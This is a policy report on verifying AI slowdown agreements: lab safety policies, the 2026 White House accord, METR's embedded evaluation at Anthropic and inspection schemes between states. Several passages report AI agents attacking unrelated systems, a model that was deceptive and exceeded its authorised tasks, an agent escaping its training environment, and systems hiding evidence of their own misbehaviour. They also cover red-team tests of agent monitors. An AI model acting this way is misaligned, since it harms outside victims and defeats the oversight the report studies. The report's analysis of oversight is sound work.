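A company can change its own policy whenever it likes, whereas changing an agreement requires the other party's consent. Anthropic's changelog lists eight revisions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some loosened a requirement shortly before it would have applied. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated that level for a new model. The company argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

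In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show its unredacted risk reports to all employees with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 instead. Other changes made the policy stricter. For example, since April 2026 the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic also publishes what it changes, which helps outsiders tell an honest adjustment from a retreat.

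The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited their competitors as a reason. One of its expert reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the two policies described above are consistent with its finding.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked Anthropic's change. A company that has promised to pause risks more embarrassment if it releases an unsafe model, and an actual pause would have been a convincing warning to everyone else. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because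 doing so could trigger a costly pause. Under the new policy it can report a high risk and carry on, so it has less reason to withhold the report, though the report is also less alarming.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. Rivals could conclude that any company's policy may be less firm than it seems. The text shows what a company intends today, but a partner to an agreement needs to know what the company will do when keeping its word harms its interests.

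### September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the companies were more willing to talk about slowing down together. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, at 10 a.m. in Washington, Amodei published his call to pace the development of frontier AI. According to Berkowitz, Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m., adding that the details still needed work.

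The main difficulty was that nobody had said how much to slow down, for how long, or how anyone would check. The only concrete commitment that day was Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators, which OpenAI soon said it would copy. OpenAI also postponed its share offering, which was a bigger sacrifice than an endorsement but did not slow the technology. When David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, he pointed to the weakness of their endorsements, which had required almost no sacrifice.

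Seventeen days later the companies signed something more formal. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The text takes up one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies building frontier models:

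1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

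The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, which probably explains the language on hacking.

The accord asks for an outside auditor, an important improvement on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues had criticised for lacking any mechanism to monitor compliance. But the auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, so other companies' leaders would learn the results only if that company chose to share them. At INPO, by contrast, the nuclear operators' chief executives saw one another's ratings. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, and a company that skips a layer faces no penalty. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the accord's six signatories.

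Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord allows its measures to become law later but creates no new regulatory requirements.

Since then, the signatories' best-known steps towards a slower pace have not been part of the accord. In November Anthropic promised 14-day waits, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on capability limits. Both companies also released new flagship models that month.

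### Restraint that no agreement required

Two decisions by OpenAI in 2026 are the best evidence that a company will sometimes hold back voluntarily. In August the company said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time it had paused any AI development because of safety concerns. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework required a pause at that level until the company had worked out better safeguards.

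OpenAI therefore appears to have kept a promise to its own disadvantage, while no rival had agreed to stop. It also had the incentive Williams and Freund describe to avoid admitting that a model had crossed the threshold. But a two-week pause is short, and the world knows about it mainly because OpenAI announced it. The company had also just been embarrassed by the Hugging Face attack, although it denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the attack.

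The second decision came in late September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported on 28 September that, according to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

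OpenAI gave up a planned product without an agreement, soon after Sacks's dare. But it had commercial reasons to do so, since customers would not have wanted a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, and another attack on an outside company could have been expensive. An untrustworthy company might well have cancelled the release too, so by Kydd's test the decision is only moderate evidence of how OpenAI would behave under a slowdown agreement. A company that cancels a release can also still use the model in its own research, which is where a secret lead would come from.

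Basu writes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. A company can ignore one warning and act on the next, especially after a public failure. An outsider who knew only about the shelved model would think too well of OpenAI, but judging it by the dismissed warnings alone might be too harsh.

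The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, doubts that such slowdowns can last and warns that Anthropic could replace OpenAI if OpenAI keeps slowing down while its rivals don't. Two weeks was not long enough to test his warning.

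### The argument over self-regulation

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* made the critics' main argument against self-regulation, that company safety policies were unenforceable and profit would weaken them. It cited two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had concluded that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Much of what happened later supports that warning. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline faced no obvious consequences, and four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause when competition grew.

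Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei probably means what he writes, but expects Anthropic's interests to prevail when they conflict with good intentions. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public, and that the regulations Amodei favours would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has. Karpf would rather have regulators enforce existing law more aggressively.

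Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that AI companies' focus on existential risk pushes aside present dangers such as AI in weapons. Asked about the company's motives, an Anthropic spokesperson said it had been calling for regulation for several years.

Companies can have self-interested reasons to keep voluntary promises. A reader with experience of such promises in other industries listed several in a reply to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A company that breaks a promise looks hypocritical to its staff, the public and regulators. If it used the promise in advertising or in statements to shareholders, it may face lawsuits. Once a large organisation has built teams and procedures around a promise, it finds them hard to dismantle. The reader added that critics who dismiss each promise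 as soon as a company makes it give other companies little reason to make one.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but Williams and Freund found that it kept all the protections it had already built. There is little clear evidence that withdrawing the promise damaged its reputation. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change but still gave it a C+, the best overall grade of nine companies. A company can evidently break a promise to some of its supporters and still rank ahead of its rivals if they are no better.

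The defenders' strongest evidence is that voluntary policies have helped to produce laws. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, which was once voluntary, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for OpenAI, which was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026. A company can also write a vaguer framework to avoid being fined.

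## Outside monitoring inside AI companies

California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but only if someone notices the breach. Researchers have been designing ways for outsiders to notice such breaches since at least 2023. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team of outside evaluators equipment, workspace and much the same access as its employees have.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

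Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), offer four versions of their stepwise pause, in which one developer's failed test halts similar work at the others too. During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. The versions differ mainly in who does the checking:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that work has stopped | Pressure to comply | Who decides when work resumes |
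|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Public opinion | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for everyone | The auditor | The auditor's contracts with each developer | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

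In the voluntary version, developer A has to trust developer B at every step, because B chooses whether to run the tests, how thoroughly to look for dangers and whether to publish what it finds. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three versions.

Under a contract, B no longer controls the testing. But A still has to find out for itself whether B has stopped work, and B could keep going and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett also doubt that frontier developers would sign such a contract.

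With a mutual auditor, A needs less trust in B and much more in the auditor, whose judgement could cost A billions of dollars. A single auditor would at least hold every developer to the same standard. If each developer could pick its own auditor, it would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and a developer that had fallen behind might welcome an alarm that stopped its rivals. Alaga and Schuett think the single-auditor version comes close to the best mix of what is desirable and what is feasible. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, now called METR.

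The legal version depends on trust in a regulator, which could investigate a developer without its consent. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought developers were more likely to sign an agreement than governments were to pass such a law.

### Amodei's plan and its first step

An auditor who tests only the models a developer hands over will miss any it withholds. Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan therefore begins by putting people inside the company. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about such dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce them.

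The plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order, but he regards the first as the key to verifying any promise about the rate of progress.

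The evaluators would check commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether a company's models behave as intended. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. A rival that waits for a product launch sees much less, because the company may already have been using the model in its own research for some time.

The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have similar access but far more power. US regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. A bank can't refuse to show them its records, and the Federal Reserve can stop a bank from growing, as it did with Wells Fargo from 2018 to 2025. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. Bank supervisors can still be slow to use their power. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found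 that they had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

Anthropic began the first step on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the team with employee-like access. The other evaluators are SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic has also held early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive details.

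OpenAI has promised to follow, but the White House accord does not require giving outside auditors the same access as employees. METR's *Updates* describe a smaller job at OpenAI in October, when one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found a number of new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

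### What METR found at Anthropic

The most revealing trial so far ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before METR's staff received employee-like access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, computing and headcount.

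According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline any request, but METR received more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records being accurate.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. The estimate is rough, and not everyone on the team agreed with it:

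| Basis of the estimate | Current speed as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run, and METR gave these answers little weight.

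Access to internal data changed the assessment of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could believe the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make that hard to maintain. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the evidence persuaded people who started out doubtful, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

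METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

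The public sentence was arguably true, but it left out how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic was indeed moving twice as fast as before, it made about eight months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. An agreement that limited the speed of AI development would need such findings sooner.

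Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models rather than anything it had observed, so it is unclear how much the review contributed.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

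Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish's argument is a commercial version of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, because the data needed to prove how fast Anthropic is moving would also help a competitor catch up. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions the argument justifies. But requiring evaluators to publish everything could speed up the race they are meant to help slow.

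Having METR stand between the company and the public is a partial solution. A rival that trusts METR learns roughly how fast Anthropic is moving without learning its methods. Congress could go further and read the unredacted assessment. Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena it. A committee with the full evidence could judge whether the redactions were reasonable, provided it could keep the contents secret.

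### When a company does not know what its systems did

Evaluators embedded in an AI company depend on the company's own monitoring. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own test, and an evaluator reading the same logs as the staff might not have made the connection any sooner.

A developer that promises to report serious incidents, or to keep its agents within an agreed limit, can keep that promise only if its alarms work. Tests like the ones METR ran at both companies are therefore important to an agreement, because they show whether a clean log means that nothing happened or that the system missed an incident. In October METR also warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

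OpenAI was more forthcoming about a later escape. By its own account, it temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models that September because an agent had escaped from a training environment. Still, the company discovered the Hugging Face attack partly because the attack had a victim with its own security team, and a training run above an agreed limit would have no victim to complain.

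### Choosing what to measure

Even with complete records, evaluators have to know what would count as a violation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests.

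Speed is easier to measure than danger, but METR's estimates show how much room for dispute remains. Suppose A and B had agreed to improve their models no faster than 1.5 times the earlier pace. Anthropic would have exceeded that limit according to METR's main analysis but not according to the analysis that includes other developers' models, and the alternative analyses are split. In Green and Porter's cartel model, evidence this ambiguous leads to either punishing honest firms or excusing dishonest ones. The parties would at least have to agree in advance on the data and the method of analysis.

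Counting computing power would be simpler, and inspectors could check it against electricity bills and chip purchases. But METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so a cap on computing power alone might not have prevented most of it.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

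The yardstick they favour is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it works with fragments of words.) If the words that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and lower scores are better. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 would have a perplexity of 8 on that pair, as if it were choosing each word from eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's scores.

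Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it is a single number, and an auditor who kept the test passages secret could calculate it the same way for every company. But on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate.

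Companies usually want their models to look capable, but under a capability limit a company gains by making its model look less capable than it is. It could submit a weaker version for testing. It could also improve its models mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it far more useful without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expects a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to push labs toward reinforcement learning. That would be perverse, because Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

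An evaluator with employee-like access could catch a company that submitted the wrong model, but could not fix a measure that leaves out important abilities. Using several measures would make them harder to game, but would lead to more arguments about how to combine them. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

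### Who checks the evaluators

A rival that relies on METR's judgement needs a reason to trust METR. The most common worry about auditors is that money will bias them, and there is good evidence for this from another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

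METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, although it used free tokens (units of AI use) from the company. It relies on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture's independence is harder to establish, because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 and helps its clients adopt Claude.

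Access may influence evaluators more than money does. METR can't do this work without the companies' permission, and Anthropic could withdraw its permission after an unwelcome report. So far, criticism has not led Anthropic to do so. METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, partly because a staff survey was too small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Five months after METR published that review, Anthropic gave it more access. But METR agreed in both that review and the November one that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic had to stop a profitable project.

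Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to see things as the staff do. Banking has had this problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision for its president and found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still know Anthropic's secrets.

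Protecting companies' secrets becomes more of a problem as one evaluator takes on more companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, which makes it the industry's closest equivalent to Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor. It is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

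A second evaluator could check the first, as the researchers did in Gujarat by measuring some smokestacks again. This is harder in AI, where few people have the skills and each extra team also learns the company's secrets. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work to answer one question at one company, and checking several companies regularly would take many more people.

### Penalties that companies cannot waive

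If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise to its rivals, METR could publish the finding but not punish the company. Only a government could impose a penalty, and the laws available in 2026 mostly punish companies for what they say rather than for how fast they build AI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to enforcing the companies' own promises. It prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a source of information inside each company.

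These duties would help with only some of the failures discussed here. The definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers, so an attack that hurt nobody might not qualify. A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The law sets no limit on the pace of development. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a secret training run like the one in the earlier example, which was worth $25 billion to the developer.

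The Federal Trade Commission relies on its much older authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Unlike METR, the commission can go to court if a company refuses to hand over evidence.

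However, the commission protects consumers, and a rival that suspects a secret training run has no right to see the commission's findings. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order against the practice and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. A company that makes no specific promises has less to fear from a law against deception, so the inquiry may encourage companies to word their commitments more loosely.

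In November, Amodei outlined new legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors with little human help), and a controlled pace at the frontier. The first three would give the government and the public better information, while the last two would restrict what companies may do. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps, including its 14-day waits.

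A statute could fix several weaknesses of the present arrangement. It could protect the companies from antitrust suits, set up a common fund to pay evaluators, give a regulator access to the evidence that Anthropic now withholds from the public, and stop a company from dismissing its evaluators when their findings start to cost it money.

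## Monitoring an AI agreement between states

Congress could require an American company to keep evaluators even if the company dislikes their findings, but foreign inspectors can work in China or the United States only as long as the host government allows it. Several groups of researchers have studied how much two rival governments could learn about each other's AI development under that constraint.

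### Three technical assessments

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, worked through a range of possible agreements and judged whether states could verify them. To avoid being too hopeful, they made four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers can train a large model across many small data centres almost as efficiently as in one big one.
2. Better algorithms may quickly increase what a developer can do with the same computing power.
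3. Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
4. Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work, so inspectors must be able to check it without learning what it is.

They reached these conclusions:

| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
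| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

A cap on training runs limits what data centres may compute, so on these assumptions states could not verify one now but could within a few years if they built the equipment. One scheme would put special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and send their records to a separate data centre that both sides had examined. Computers there would analyse the records without revealing their contents. This is meant to avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by letting the rival learn whether the work complied but not how it was done.

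Baker and colleagues based their "six layers" report on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They considered states determined to hide violations, but only violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three of the layers are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think these three could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

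*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) finds that many of the best technical tools for verification do not exist yet, but that physical access can often replace them. If one state doesn't trust another's chips to report their own activity, its inspectors could visit the data centre, look at how the machines are connected and ask to see what they are running.

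The three assessments largely agree, but they are not independent. Scher also worked on the report by Harack and colleagues, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the six layers. None of the three tested a complete monitoring system against a government trying to defeat it.

### Chips, data centres, training runs and staff

Advanced chips are relatively easy to count because few companies can make them. AI Frontiers' August 2026 proposal would require the leading producers to hand over records of the chips they made and sold. Inspectors would compare the total with the number of chips at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use as a precaution.

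Even a good count of chips can miss a lot of computing power. Suppose a country has 2 million advanced chips and the inspectors' total is 3 percent too low, so 60,000 chips are unaccounted for. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 chip in training, together they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

How much this matters depends on the limit on training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The 60,000 missing chips could reach that limit in 12 hours, and 290 chips could reach it in 100 days. The draft therefore requires monitoring of any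 cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would take 16 H100s about five years to reach the limit.

A few hundred chips is far below the scale that Baker and colleagues studied, so their cautious optimism doesn't extend to a limit this strict. Inspectors could verify a looser limit more easily because they would only have to find very large clusters. But as algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, so a loose limit will protect less.

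Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land, power and cooling. Small ones are easier to miss, so the first assumption by Harack and colleagues is very important. A search that finds nothing should build much trust only when it would probably have found a hidden project if there were one. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a hidden project. If American intelligence agencies would discover such a project 60 percent of the time within a year, a year without a discovery lowers the chance to 9 percent, and a second year lowers it to 4 percent. If they would discover it only 10 percent of the time, a year without a discovery lowers the chance only to 18 percent.

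Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to check what its chips are doing. For a declared training run, the developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random and rerun them on computers they trust to see whether the results match. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the intervals, rerunning 50 intervals has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one false one. Inspectors also add up the computing that the declared work needed and compare it with the total estimated from power meter readings. A large difference could mean that the developer left some work out of its declaration.

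Neither half of this method is ready. Baker and colleagues list two problems as unsolved: recognising code and data designed to escape detection in a partial rerun, and accurately estimating how much power a run should use if the developer is hiding nothing. An honest developer with inefficient software might appear to be hiding work, which would produce the false alarms that make agreements hard to keep.

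Research staff may know about violations that no meter can detect. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person has a 1 percent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance of exposure is 87 percent for a project with 200 people and 26 percent for one with 30. Whistleblowing may therefore become less effective as AI takes over more of the research and secret projects need fewer people. Staff are also less likely to talk in a country that punishes whistleblowers severely.

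Combining imperfect monitoring methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If six methods each have an independent 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they have an 88 percent chance. But if three of them rely on the same incomplete list of data centres, all three will miss a violation at an unlisted site, and the chance of catching it falls to 66 percent.

### Whether human inspectors could start now

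AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without new technology, through what it calls whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would see roughly what a company's head of security sees, but could not change anything. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. With help from AI, inspectors would look first at the jobs that used the most computing and check whether they were meant to make models more capable. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision and whether agents are starting training runs themselves. They would measure how much more capable a model became during post-training, the later stage in which developers refine its skills and behaviour.

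AI Frontiers says such an agreement would not need to rely "on goodwill or trust". Each country would have its own reason to make sure the other was not being reckless, because a dangerous AI could harm both wherever it was built. A country that refused inspectors would also struggle to hide its projects and protect them from theft and sabotage.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. Much of their disagreement with AI Frontiers comes from different assumptions about secrecy. They require a method that protects even military secrets, while AI Frontiers expects governments to let a rival's inspectors read almost everything inside their AI companies. Engineers can't determine which of these arrangements a government would accept.

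AI Frontiers argues that AI companies' secrets leak even without inspections. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack computers. But secrets that leak slowly can still be valuable. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would make little sense if other developers already had that evidence. The leading side would also reveal more through inspections than it learned. If inspections cut a seven-month American lead to two months, the United States would have to decide whether the slowdown was worth losing five months of its lead.

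AI Frontiers also points out that Russian and American inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades. These visits took place even in years of serious tension, which is good evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. However, the inspectors counted warheads and did not read the weapons designers' messages. Inspecting a whole lab would reveal how the technology works, and arms control negotiators usually tried to avoid such disclosures.

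Inspectors who watch every known company could still miss a hidden project elsewhere. The AI Frontiers proposal relies on chip counts to find such projects, so its success depends on how accurate those counts are. It also focuses on companies and barely covers military or intelligence agencies that might train models themselves.

amodo puts more weight on new technology, arguing in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology would let both countries slow down without "having to naively trust one another". Scher and Thiergart's finding suggests that the countries need not wait until this technology is complete. Human inspectors could begin with civilian companies and with rules that are hard to break secretly, such as a ban on very large training runs. AI Frontiers likewise expects governments to use the time gained to develop better methods.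 But inspecting civilian companies would not reassure a government that mainly fears a secret military project.

### Where these schemes still need trust

Under whole-lab inspection, the United States would not have to believe that China's leaders had good intentions, and China would not have to believe it of American leaders. Each would still have to rely on the other in several ways. Judging by these assessments, a rival's confidence would look roughly like this:

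| What inspectors check | How confident a rival could be today | What it would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fairly confident of the total, less so of the last few percent | Producers' records, including those for chips sold years ago |
| Large data centres | Very confident of finding them | That no important work is going on at small or secret sites |
| Training runs | Fairly confident with full access to the site, much less without it | The logs, and the software that reads them |
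| Research staff | Uncertain | That someone who knew of a violation would speak up |

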